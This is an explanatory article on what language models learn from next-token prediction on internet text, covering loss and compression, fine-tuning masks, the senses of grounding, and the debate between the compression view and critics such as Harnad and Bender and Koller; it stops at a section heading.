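# What language models learn from internet text about the world and the people they talk to

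## How a language model learns from text

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Chatbots like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Developers build a model mainly by having it repeatedly predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing. The model does not explore the world or try things out during this stage, but afterwards it can explain how to descale a kettle and adapt the explanation for an engineer or a child.

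Researchers and philosophers who agree on how this training works disagree about what a model can learn from it. Some hold that predicting text well enough requires a model of the world behind the text. Others hold that text alone cannot supply meaning, or that copying what people wrote differs from learning how the world responds. Still others hold that the model mostly learns about people, namely the authors and characters whose writing it can continue.

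### Predicting the next token

Before a model processes any text, software splits the text into tokens, which may be full words, parts of words such as "-ing", or punctuation marks (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023, *The Vector Grounding Problem*). The model turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The training program compares these probabilities with the token that came next in the text, then adjusts the model's parameters to make that token slightly more probable in that context and the others slightly less. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct answer is the next token. This process is called pretraining, and it produces a base model.

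Take the five-word sentence "Anna put the kettle on", and count each word as one token. The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

| Text so far | True next word | Probability the model gave it | Loss (−ln of the probability) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | put | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| Anna put | the | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| Anna put the | kettle | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| Anna put the kettle | on | 0.80 | 0.22 |

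The average of the last column is 2.49. That average is the cross-entropy loss, also known as log-perplexity, and Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, gives the same recipe: look up the probability of each true token, take the negative natural logarithm, average the results. In symbols,

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $x_t$ is the true token, $x_{<t}$ is everything before it, $\theta$ stands for the parameters and $T$ is the number of predictions. Raising $e$ to the power 2.49 gives the perplexity, about 12, so the model was on average as unsure as someone choosing among 12 equally likely words. If an update doubled the probability of "kettle" to 0.04, the loss on that word would drop to 3.22 and the average to 2.31.

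The loss depends only on the words the author wrote, even though "Anna put the baby down" would have been equally good English.

Loss also measures compression. With base-2 logarithms, a token's loss is the number of bits needed to store it for anyone who has the same model. Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, measured compression on news articles that appeared about a year after the release of Qwen3, a family of open models. The ordinary compression program gzip needed 3.03 bits per byte of text, the smallest Qwen3 model needed 0.80, and one with 14 billion parameters needed 0.60. The models can hardly have memorised articles written after their release, so the saving must come from regularities that carry over from older text. These figures exclude the size of the models themselves. Including the weights, the smallest model needed 4,801 bits per byte on the same small file.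 On James Joyce's *Finnegans Wake*, the larger model needed 1.87 bits per byte, about three times its figure for the news, so interpreting a loss figure requires knowing what text it was measured on.

Base models are still getting better at prediction, and lately much faster. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed log-perplexity as a common yardstick for AI developers and published OpenAI's record. Cotra and Denain fitted a trend to that record in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. The test text was code from OpenAI's codebase rather than conversation. Log-perplexity measures how well a model predicts tokens, not whether it solves tasks, though Raschka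 finds that it tracks perceived real-world performance surprisingly well.

### What the text is a record of

The best way to see what goes into pretraining is to look at a model whose makers published everything. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes one such family of models, from the Allen Institute for AI. Their pretraining mix holds 5.93 trillion tokens, of which 76.1% come from web pages, 13.6% from academic documents and 6.89% from program code. Wikipedia and Wikibooks together make up 0.04%.

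The team started with 252.6 billion web documents and filtered them in several steps, none of which checked whether a page was true. Removing spam, adult sites, pages that were too short, too long or too repetitive, and anything not in English left 38.8 billion. Removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. An automatic classifier then scored the remaining pages for quality. It had been trained on examples of good text that included chatbot conversations and plain-language answers to questions. The team included the best pages up to seven times in the training mix.

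The corpus is made up of records that people left while doing other things. A nurse complains about a night shift, someone reviews a cousin's restaurant, a teenager guesses at the answer to a physics question, and a novelist invents a murder. Some of these people saw what they describe, some acted and wrote down what happened, and some were joking or lying. The corpus contains only their text, as sequences of tokens, and not the hospital ward or what the nurse was thinking.

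People did not write all of the text that language models learn from. The pretraining mix in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) includes synthetic web text, machine-translated German, and about 1.57 trillion tokens of the worked examples that other developers save for later training. Ettinger and colleagues held such material back for midtraining, a much shorter stage of 100 billion tokens that comes after pretraining but before the base model is finished. A model that learns from another model's text is one step further removed from the world that the text describes.

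For human writing, the chain runs from world to author to text to model. Something happens, or doesn't. A person notices part of it, forms a belief, wants something from some reader, and writes. The model gets the writing. As a formula:

$$p(\text{text}) = \sum_{\text{world}}\sum_{\text{author}} p(\text{world})\; p(\text{author} \mid \text{world})\; p(\text{text} \mid \text{author})$$

Here "author" covers what the person knows, believes and wants. The probability of a text is a sum over all the situations and authors that could have produced it. Pretraining fits this total probability. The four positions disagree mostly about whether the model comes to represent any of the situations or authors in the process, and how well.

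The formula also shows why the probability that someone writes a statement differs from the probability that it is true. Imagine a forum for people who believe that NASA staged the moon landings, and a post that begins "The Apollo astronauts really landed in". A model that gives most of the probability to "Nevada" will get a lower loss than one that gives most of it to "the Sea of Tranquillity". Training favors the first model, which is the correct result by the standard of predicting text. In most writing the two probabilities are correlated, because many authors report honestly on the same world and their mistakes tend to differ. But the strength of the correlation varies by topic, and the gap between the probabilities is one source of the confident falsehoods known as hallucinations. There are also many truths that nobody writes down, such as the number of spoons in Anna's kitchen.

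### Learning without acting

A child who grabs a hot kettle by the body will reach for the handle next time. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) describes the general form of this kind of learning as a loop. At each moment $t$, the world is in some state $s_t$, which the learner observes only in part. The learner takes an action $a_t$, and the world moves to a new state with probability $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$, so the next state depends partly on the action. The learner observes the result, adds it to its history and chooses again. It can learn a policy, which picks an action given the history, and a world model, which predicts how the situation will change, including in response to an action.

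During pretraining, a model's predictions don't affect the text that follows. The model might give "kettle" a probability of 0.02, but the next word is still "kettle" because someone wrote it years ago. Training corrects the model at every token, using the text as the standard. If the model mispredicts a word in a bread recipe, training makes the recipe's word more likely. This correction doesn't depend on how the bread turns out, so training also moves the model toward any errors in the recipe.

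This contrast is real but easy to overstate, because a lot of text records people trying things and seeing what happens, as in bug reports, lab notebooks and forum posts like "I tried this and the light came on". Zhu points out that if a sequence of observations and actions is written out as tokens, ordinary next-token prediction teaches a model both a policy, by predicting the actions, and a world model, by predicting the observations that follow. Zhu adds that a model that produces plausible sequences may not reliably predict the results of unfamiliar interventions or what happens over long stretches of time.

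### In-context learning

A model's parameters usually stay fixed after training, but its predictions still adapt to the text it is given, which researchers call in-context learning. If a user tells a model that a "florp" is a left-handed teapot and asks for a sentence about one, the model can use the word properly, though no training document contained it. In the loss formula above, the user's message changes $x_{<t}$ but not $\theta$. Pretraining would encourage this ability because documents define a term on page one and use it on page thirty, tables keep their format, and characters keep their names, so a model that picks up such patterns predicts the rest of the document better.

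A model gets most of its information about a particular private person from the conversation itself. It loses that information when the conversation ends, unless the surrounding software saves notes and pastes them into the next conversation.

### From base model to assistant

A base model given a question may answer it, or may continue with more questions as if writing an exam. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Ettinger and colleagues used the three usual methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce good replies in example dialogues. In preference tuning, it learns from pairs of better and worse replies. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own attempts and receives a score, for instance from a program that checks a mathematical answer. Reinforcement learning is the only one of the three in which the model learns from the results of its own attempts. Training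 the base model took the Olmo team about 47 days, and post-training took about nine. Raschka's rule of thumb is that pretraining gives the model knowledge and post-training lets it draw on that knowledge.

The example dialogues used in fine-tuning contain both sides of a conversation, but developers usually compute the loss only on the assistant's words. This matters a good deal for what models learn about the people they talk to. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) gives the formula, which multiplies each token's loss by 1 if the token belongs to the assistant's reply and by 0 otherwise. If a user writes "my kettle smells funny" and the assistant suggests vinegar, training makes the model more likely to suggest vinegar but does not train it to predict the complaint. The complaint still shapes the reply because dialogue masked from the loss remains available as context, as *Stranger, Fan, or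 Peer?* (2026) makes explicit. The usual justification, given in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), is that computing loss on the prompt "wastes gradient signal" and can lead the model to memorise prompts.

Developers can mask more than the user's text. *Thinking with Programming Vision* (2025), which trains models to work on images by calling software tools, also masks the tools' output. In Zhu's terms, that fine-tuning teaches a policy (when to call which tool) but not a world model (what the tool will return). Masking is a convention, and not every training stage uses it. The training recipe in *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) applies it in fine-tuning but not in midtraining.

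A chat model has therefore usually had a lot of practice predicting all sorts of people, and then a stage of practice predicting only the assistant. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) asked assistant models to play the user. The models did it badly, and better assistants made worse users. When the researchers instead trained models to write like users and had them talk to GPT-4o, a strong assistant from 2024, GPT-4o's score on coding and mathematics conversations fell from 74.6% to 57.4%. Training only on the assistant's words may not be the only reason assistant models play users badly, because post-training also pushes them towards thorough, tidy, error-free prose, which is not how people type at a chatbot. Writing like a user is also a different skill from recognising what sort of user is writing.

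The leading models now learn from more than text prediction. GPT-4 already learned from images as well as text in 2023, and training on images has since become standard among leading models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from 2026, builds on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment work (getting a model to act as people intend). Microsoft AI (2026) designed the reinforcement learning for its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1 to keep improving the model over many thousands of steps. A model trained only on text is now either a research case or one stage in building a larger system. Arguments about what text alone can teach therefore apply most directly to base models. Applying them to a finished assistant requires first working out how much of its ability came from images and reinforcement learning.

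### Three things called grounding

People who argue about these models often use the word "grounding", but they mean different things by it. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish the senses, and Anna's kettle can illustrate the three that matter most.

Referential grounding is what connects a word or an internal state to the thing in the world it is about. It is whatever makes "kettle" a word for kettles and "Paris" a name for the city.

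Sensorimotor grounding connects a word to perception and bodily action. For "kettle", that would include its hiss, its weight when full, and the tilt of the wrist when pouring.

Communicative grounding means building common ground, which is what the people in a conversation know and know they share. The psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan described it in 1991 as a process in which "the participants try to establish that what has been said has been understood". If Anna calls out "it's boiled" and someone answers "the blue one?", they are building common ground.

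A speaker can have one of these kinds of grounding without another. Two people may both refer to kettles and still fail to reach common ground because each has a different kettle in mind. The difference between referential and sensorimotor grounding is less obvious. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that sensorimotor grounding connects representations within a system, so it cannot by itself explain how they refer to the world. A mental picture of a kettle needs something to make it represent a kettle, just as the word "kettle" does. They conclude that a camera and a body are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference.

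Relational grounding is the ties between words and other words, such as "bachelor" and "unmarried". Text contains many of these ties. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) argues that if a language model's states are about anything, it is because people's use of words for real things has left traces in how the words relate to one another, and training can turn those traces into stable numerical relations inside the model.

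## The view that predicting text requires a model of the world

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and was its chief scientist until 2024, thinks that continued improvement at next-token prediction requires working out what the text is about. Pachocki, who succeeded him, holds a similar view and has published numbers in support of it. The argument for this view starts from compression.

### From prediction to compression

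A model's loss in bits is the size of the text after compression. Conversely, a compressor that stores a text $x$ in $L(x)$ bits becomes a predictor if $x$ is given the probability $2^{-L(x)}$. This equivalence goes back to Claude Shannon's source coding theorem. Pachocki relies on it and uses "prediction" and "compression" interchangeably.

A file might contain a million lines like "347 + 588 = 935". An ordinary compression program can take advantage of the file being mostly digits, but it will still use several bits for every answer. Someone who knows how to add can delete all the answers and attach a short program that recalculates them. This gives a shorter description of the file, which contains addition because addition produced the answers. Holders of the view argue that, in the same way, kitchens, courtrooms and quarrels produced the internet's text, so the shortest description of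 that text will include a good deal about how they work.

The trade-off can be written as

$$\text{total length} = L(M) + \sum_{t} -\log_2 p_M(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $L(M)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the model $M$ and the sum is the size of the text once $M$ has compressed it. A new piece of machinery in the model is worth having if it saves more bits on the text than it adds to $L(M)$. Suppose a working knowledge of household chemistry takes up a megabyte, or 8 million bits. On a corpus the size of Olmo 3's pretraining mix, 5.93 trillion tokens, it breaks even if it saves a little over a millionth of a bit per token. Knowledge is cheap at that scale. (Greene's figure of 4,801 bits per byte came from the opposite situation, a large model and a tiny file.)

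OpenAI's researchers have thought in these terms for some time. The machine-learning company Weights & Biases reports that the GPT-4.5 team adopted the slogan "pre-training is compression" and tied it to Solomonoff induction. Solomonoff induction is an idealised method of prediction that considers every program that could have produced the data and gives shorter ones more weight. No computer can carry it out, because no general procedure finds the shortest program for a given text.

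Real pretraining also falls short of the ideal because developers fix the number of parameters in advance and the loss does not penalize wasteful use of them. The argument must therefore also assume that training a network of limited size tends to find solutions that use parameters efficiently. The mathematics of compression does not establish this, but it seems plausible for a model with far fewer parameters than training tokens, which cannot store its corpus word for word.

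### The detective novel

Sutskever gave the best-known illustration in a 2023 conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia. In his example, a model is given a detective novel with a complicated plot, many characters and scattered clues. On the last page, the detective is about to name the murderer, and the model has to predict the next word. Sutskever argued that the model must have understood the book to do this well. He described text as a projection of the world, and thought that a network that learns to predict text learns something about the people and situations behind it.

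If a detective novel has six suspects and a model can't tell who is guilty, the best it can do is give each name a probability of 1/6, for a loss of 1.79. A model that has followed the clues and gives the right name a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.11. That is a big difference on one token, but over a novel of 100,000 tokens it improves the average loss by only 0.000017. If the culprit's name were the only place where the plot mattered, learning to follow plots would barely reduce the training loss.

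Proponents reply that the plot affects the text on nearly every page, including who flinches when someone mentions the will and who could have known that the study was locked. They also argue that once a model has learned spelling, grammar and the habits of the genre, keeping track of the story is one of the few ways left to reduce its loss.

However, a model can name the culprit more than 1/6 of the time without following the plot, either by learning that some novelists nearly always pick the least likely suspect or by learning the ending from reviews. The example makes a strong case that near-perfect prediction of unfamiliar novels requires following the plot, but a weaker case that any particular model follows it when its loss is well short of perfect.

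### Predictors and imitators

In the essay *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argues that a model trained on human writing could become cleverer than the humans who wrote it, because predicting what a person writes may take more ability than the person has. Imitating someone, as Yudkowsky uses the term, takes only as much ability as that person has.

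One of Yudkowsky's examples is a list of numbers followed by their prime factors. A line might read "54,173,879 = 7,919 × 6,841". The author can produce it quickly by picking two primes and multiplying them. A model reading from left to right sees the product first and has to factor it to predict the rest, which is much harder. Similarly, a scientist can run an experiment and write down what happened, but a model predicting the paper has to know how the experiment would turn out. Mistakes are also easier to make than to predict. The model also has to predict the writing of every author, while each author only has to produce their own.

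Yudkowsky's essay seems right to me that the training objective doesn't limit models to human ability, because predicting an author can take more ability than being that author. But a model may not learn everything that would improve its predictions. Suppose it is trained on a list of products with their prime factors, and the first factor has four digits. Guessing blindly among the 9,000 four-digit numbers gives a loss of 9.1 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms). A model that has learned only that the factors are always prime has 1,061 candidates, so its loss drops to 7.0 without any factoring. Yudkowsky grants that GPT models won't factor large numbers this way, and the essay leaves open how much any given model has learned.

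### OpenAI's record

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki supports this view with the log-perplexity of OpenAI's base models over four years. Developers use many techniques, Pachocki writes, but these mostly harness the intelligence that comes from training a compressor on a very large body of data. On this account, pretraining creates the capabilities and later methods bring them out. (The section on acting and seeing the results covers whether reinforcement learning does more than that.)

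The perplexities below follow Raschka in taking the logarithms as natural. With base 2, the first three would be 1.99, 1.88 and 1.69 instead.

| Base model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the true token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 0.40 |
| A 2026 model that produced major mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 0.47 |
| The range Pachocki is watching | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | 0.50 |

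Small differences in loss per token compound across a text. On a file of 1,000 tokens, a drop from 0.91 to 0.76 makes the true text about $10^{65}$ times more probable.

The last row is a forecast. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki as expecting "further transformative capabilities" in that range, while admitting that he does not know what they will be. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints a comment by Yudkowsky that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on the scale. The theory that lower loss brings new abilities is hard to refute if it does not specify which ones.

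The recent acceleration offers a better test. Going from 0.91 to 0.76 would take about seven years at the pace that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found for 2022 to early 2026, and about one year at the pace since then. If compression is the main source of capability, capability should have sped up at about the same time, but by the usual measures it apparently didn't. The Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) covers a METR research note on the puzzle, by Kinniment, Shetty and Goodrich. Neither the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which tracks performance across benchmarks, nor METR's own index has a matching break in trend. The size of the break in loss is uncertain, somewhere between four and ten times depending on how one fits the lines.

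Kinniment and colleagues suggest that models also differ in how well they use many output tokens, for example by reasoning at length before answering. Improving this can raise benchmark scores while barely changing the base model's loss. If OpenAI made most of its gains this way before 2026 and through pretraining afterwards, the indices could rise smoothly throughout. METR presents this only as a hypothesis, and it is a reasonable one. Accepting it means giving up the simplest version of Pachocki's claim, because a second factor would also be driving capability.

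Another, more mundane explanation for the acceleration is that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem, and applied two years of accumulated research at once. The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, calls this the null hypothesis to beat. If it is correct, the jump is a poor guide to the future pace of research. It wouldn't weaken the compression argument, which isn't about how quickly anyone should get better at compressing.

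The period before the jump fits this view less well. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. He concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, the company's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning models.

### What a lower loss leaves open

Even if the loss figures are exactly right, they are averages, so they don't show what the better model learned. The whole drop from 0.91 to 0.76 could come from one token in ten, if the model's probability for those tokens rose from 0.2 to 0.9 and nothing else changed. These tokens might be the values that a program computes, which take some understanding of the program to predict. They might equally be variable names and formatting, which take familiarity with the programmers' style, or the names of functions in a popular library, which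 the model could predict from memory.

OpenAI's test code is private, so it is unlikely to be in the web text a model trained on. But code is a narrow kind of writing, and newer models train on more of it. Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, checked whether this matters, using 19 reasoning models with public weights, from 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Ivanov measured the perplexity of their base models on web text, code and a miscellaneous mix, all written after the models' training data ended. The three sets of perplexities correlated strongly, and the choice between them made little difference to the results. This is decent evidence that progress in predicting code reflects progress in predicting other text too, though it comes from other companies' models.

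Differences between tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, also distort comparisons of loss per token. Suppose a model needs 900 nats to encode a file. If its tokenizer cuts the file into 1,000 tokens, the loss is 0.90 per token. If it cuts the file into 1,100, the loss is 0.82, though the model predicts the file equally well. Davidmanheim warns that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which makes any direct comparison misleading. Mowshowitz says OpenAI's curve may not correct for the company's change of tokenizer at GPT-4o. The new tokenizer generally uses fewer tokens, so without a correction, the flat stretch could hide some real progress. Ivanov's figures are adjusted for this.

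Loss also correlates with capability. Ivanov found that base-model perplexity and release date together account for 90% of the variance in models' ECI scores. The compression view implies such a correlation, but other views are also consistent with it. Developers tend to improve the data, model size and training recipe together, so many properties of a model improve at once. The tests also resemble the training text. *Benchmarks Are Not That Out of Distribution* (2026) cites earlier findings that models do better on a benchmark when its vocabulary is more common in the pretraining corpus. A model could therefore improve on both perplexity and ECI score by knowing common material better.

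The most serious difficulty is that even a very short description of some data need not resemble what produced the data. For example, harbour authorities have long predicted tides by adding up a few dozen waves of different lengths, with heights and timings fitted to past measurements. This compresses the tide tables extremely well, but it doesn't represent the water or the coastline, and it can't predict how the tides would change if someone built a wall across the harbour. A world model has to predict the effects of such changes to be useful for choosing actions. Training a model to predict text favours whatever regularities help with the text it gets, and whether those include the causes depends on how much the text varies. For instance, training on many engineers' reports about harbour walls would favour a better theory of tides.

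### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic responded to Pachocki within two weeks. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve and agreed that loss is an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But Kaplan objected that loss leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. A Japanese summary, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), gives the figures for four OpenAI models, with their scores on a capability index that Anthropic uses.

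| Model | Pretraining loss (approximate) | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI trained o1 and o3 to reason at length through reinforcement learning. They have practically the same loss as GPT-4o but score far higher. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scores below o1 and o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly equal losses, and score 130, 133 and 140.

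Kaplan's other two objections are to using loss as a legal or voluntary limit on AI development. First, developers could change a model's loss by changing how they train it or how they format the test. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity, however capable it is. Second, a cap on loss might push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous.

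Pachocki could defend the compression view by arguing that GPT-4o's base model already contained most of what o3 could do, and that reinforcement learning taught o3 to use it. The table is compatible with that argument, but not with using loss to rank finished systems. Ivanov estimates that at a fixed perplexity, the open models' ECI scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the 13.3 points a year at the open-weight frontier. If one accepts a straight-line fit to 19 models, roughly half of recent progress came without better compression. Pretraining could still be where a model learns about the world, but neither Kaplan nor Ivanov looked inside a model to check.

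### Where the view sticks its neck out

If predicting text requires a model of the world, then a network trained only on records of a system should learn to represent that system's hidden state and use that representation to make its predictions. A network trained on lists of chess moves, for instance, should keep track of the board, even though the lists never show it. Anyone who thinks that models learn only surface patterns has to deny this, and a later section covers the experiments. Philosophical critics of text-only learning, by contrast, can accept that the network contains something with the structure of a board but deny that it is about a board.

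The view also implies that a model trained only to predict text can correctly predict things that no author of that text knew. One test would be to give a base model the methods section of an experiment run after its training data ended. On the compression view, a good enough model should assign high probability to the actual result, even where experts would have guessed wrong. A model that has only learned to imitate people should assign high probability to the experts' guess instead. The mathematics that AI systems have produced in 2026 doesn't show which prediction is right, because those systems learned from reinforcement as well as from text.

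A model has to predict "Nevada" on the forum where people deny the moon landings and "the Sea of Tranquillity" in an encyclopedia. If the compression argument is right, the most compact way to do both is to store a single account of what happened, along with what each group of writers believes about it. The model would then keep the same account of the landing whoever is speaking. If a model instead learns only a collection of voices, it would not need a shared account, and its answer should change with the voice at every level of its processing.

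## The view that text alone cannot supply meaning

Even if a network trained on chess moves tracks the board perfectly, its pattern of numbers would equally match anything else with the same structure. The philosophical critics conclude that the pattern represents chess only to people who already know the game.

Some of the same critics also predict that systems trained on text will fail at particular tasks. That is a separate claim. A model's success at those tasks would disprove the prediction but would not show whether text alone can supply meaning.

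### A dictionary with no way out

Harnad, in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), imagines someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Looking up one unknown string of characters leads endlessly to others. A person who already speaks a language might manage by drawing on that language and their experience of the world, as codebreakers have done to decipher ancient scripts. Harnad thinks that nobody could learn a first language this way, and that a program that only manipulates symbols faces the same problem.

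Harnad was criticizing the artificial intelligence of the time, which combined symbols using explicit rules that referred only to the symbols' shapes. People could read the output as being about horses or bank loans, but Harnad considered that meaning "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". The symbol grounding problem is the question of how a system's symbols could have meaning of their own. It builds on John Searle's 1980 Chinese room thought experiment, in which a person who knows no Chinese follows rules to answer Chinese questions perfectly without understanding the questions or the answers.

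In Harnad's solution, a learner must connect some words to the senses before it can learn others from text. For example, the learner sees many horses and picks up the features that distinguish them from mules and donkeys. Once it has connected "horse" and "stripes" to the senses in this way, it can learn the word "zebra" from the sentence "a zebra is a horse with stripes" without seeing a zebra.

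Harnad did not count neural networks as symbol systems, and proposed using them to link names to sensory input. But a model that reads only text has no sensory input to link. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore restate the problem for vectors, the lists of numbers a language model computes with, and call it the vector grounding problem. They ask how these vectors can be about anything in the world, without a person to interpret them, if the model combines them by arithmetic alone.

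### The octopus and the bear

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made the best-known case against language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They define form as any observable realisation of language, such as ink marks, bytes or movements of the mouth. A communicative intent is what a speaker wants to achieve by speaking, and it concerns something outside language. Someone who says "open the window" has a window in mind. Meaning is then a relation

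$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

that is, a set of pairs $(e, i)$, each made up of an expression and an intent it can convey. Understanding is getting from $e$ back to $i$. Listeners do this by combining an expression's conventional meaning, which is the same in every context, with what they know about the situation. "It's boiled" can be an offer of tea or a complaint about an egg.

According to this argument, a language model's training data contains expressions but neither the intents behind them nor the world those intents concern. A learner, however clever, can't work out one side of a relation from seeing only the other. So a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning.

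The doubtful step is the claim that the learner sees only one side. If what people mean affects the words they choose, the words are evidence of what they mean, and a learner could in principle tell apart any two situations that would lead people to write differently. Coelho Mollo and Millière make an objection of this kind. Language partly follows the patterns of the world. For example, people usually narrate events in the order they happened and mention what is near them first, as in "here and there".

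Bender and Koller support their argument with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. It then cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

Bender and Koller expect the octopus to manage small talk, which serves mainly a social purpose. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends B instructions for building one and asks for suggestions. The octopus doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to and can't try the design, so it answers with the sort of praise that B used to send after similar messages. A may be satisfied, but only because A supplies all of the reply's meaning. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to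 make a weapon. Bender and Koller hold that the octopus must fail here, because a useful answer has to connect the words with real sticks and a real bear.

Bender and Koller also tried the bear question on GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, which replied "You're not going to get away with this!" GPT-2 couldn't complete "Three plus five equals" either, and they argued that no model trained purely to predict text could.

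### What can be proved

William Merrill, a computer scientist, has co-written formal results that favour each side. The first paper, *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg, Schwartz and colleagues, 2021), concerns a learner that gets its information from assertions, which are statements that two expressions have the same value, like the line "assert 2 + 3 == 5" in a computer program. The learner can ask whether any two expressions have the same value in any context, and it always gets a correct answer. It has to use these answers to build a representation of each expression, so that comparing two representations shows whether the expressions have the same value in a given context, but it doesn't have to find out what that value is.

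The learner can succeed if every expression has the same value wherever it occurs. To represent an expression, it goes through all possible expressions in a fixed order and picks the first one with the same value, so "2 + 3" and "9 − 4" might both be represented by "5". But if the same expression can take different values in different contexts, the task "can become uncomputable", as Xie and Alanwar (2026) summarise the result in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*.

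Suppose, for example, that a programming language has a hidden constant $M$, and the expression is "$n < M$", where $n$ gets its value elsewhere in the program. The learner asks whether the expression equals "true" when $n$ is 1, then 2, and so on up to a million, and the answer is always yes. The answer might stay yes for every larger $n$, or $M$ might be 1,000,001. The learner has to settle on a representation after finitely many questions, so it can never be sure which is the case.

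The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee of getting every case right, but a learner could still be right about the first million cases, which would be enough for most purposes. In this example, seeing the actual values would not help the learner, because the problem comes from having finitely many observations, and people also have only finitely many.

The more favourable result comes from Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*. One sentence entails another if the second is true in every situation where the first is, as "Anna has a red kettle" entails "Anna has a kettle". The proof assumes speakers who say only true things, try to be informative and don't waste words, following the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation. After "Anna has a red kettle", such a speaker has as little reason to add "Anna has a kettle"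 as to say "Anna has a kettle" twice. This gives a test that uses only the probabilities of texts:

$$\frac{p(x, y)}{p(x, \text{end})} = \frac{p(y, y)}{p(y, \text{end})}$$

The left side compares how often speakers add sentence $y$ after $x$ with how often they stop after $x$. The right side compares how often they repeat $y$ with how often they stop after saying it once. Under the paper's assumptions, the two sides are equal exactly when $x$ entails $y$, so a model that predicted these speakers perfectly would contain all the entailments between their sentences.

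In *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (2024), Merrill, Wu and colleagues ran the test on real models, which are imperfect and learn from authors who waste words. The test detected entailment well above chance, but in the opposite direction from the theory. Entailed sentences were more likely to follow than the theory predicts, apparently because people repeat themselves when they explain things. The assumption that speakers avoid redundancy was wrong, but the models had still learned something about entailment from text.

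Even a complete list of entailments would only relate sentences to other sentences. It would show that "this is a red kettle" entails "this is a kettle", but it wouldn't explain what a kettle is.

### Meaning as a role among other meanings

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reply that relations of this kind are a large part of what meaning is. They rely on conceptual role semantics, the theory that a concept gets its meaning from how it relates to other concepts. The theory is easiest to accept for a word like "Tuesday", which doesn't refer to anything we can see or touch. Someone who knows that Tuesday follows Monday, comes every seven days and is usually a working day knows most of what there is to know about it. If the theory is right, researchers have to examine how a model's internal states relate to one another to decide whether it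 has meanings, because they can't tell from its training data alone.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) doubts that the theory applies to language models, because the theory describes a different kind of processing and relies on existing non-linguistic representations. But the paper accepts that models may still develop representations that track aspects of the world.

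A harder problem for the reply is that one set of relations can fit two different worlds. In a mirror image of our whole world, including its laws of physics, people would write exactly the same text as we do, but their "left" would mean our right. A model trained on their text would be identical to one trained on ours, so the conceptual roles inside the model can't determine which side "left" stands for.

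Left and right are unusual because few things have such a perfect counterpart. Xie and Alanwar report Anders Søgaard's argument that models can probably learn reference from raw text, because the higher-order statistics of which words occur together are stable across languages and across modalities such as text and images. If the relations between "kettle" and other words are intricate enough, only kettles will fit them. The right match could then be discovered, but a critic can still ask what makes that match the model's own.

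### Reference by inheritance

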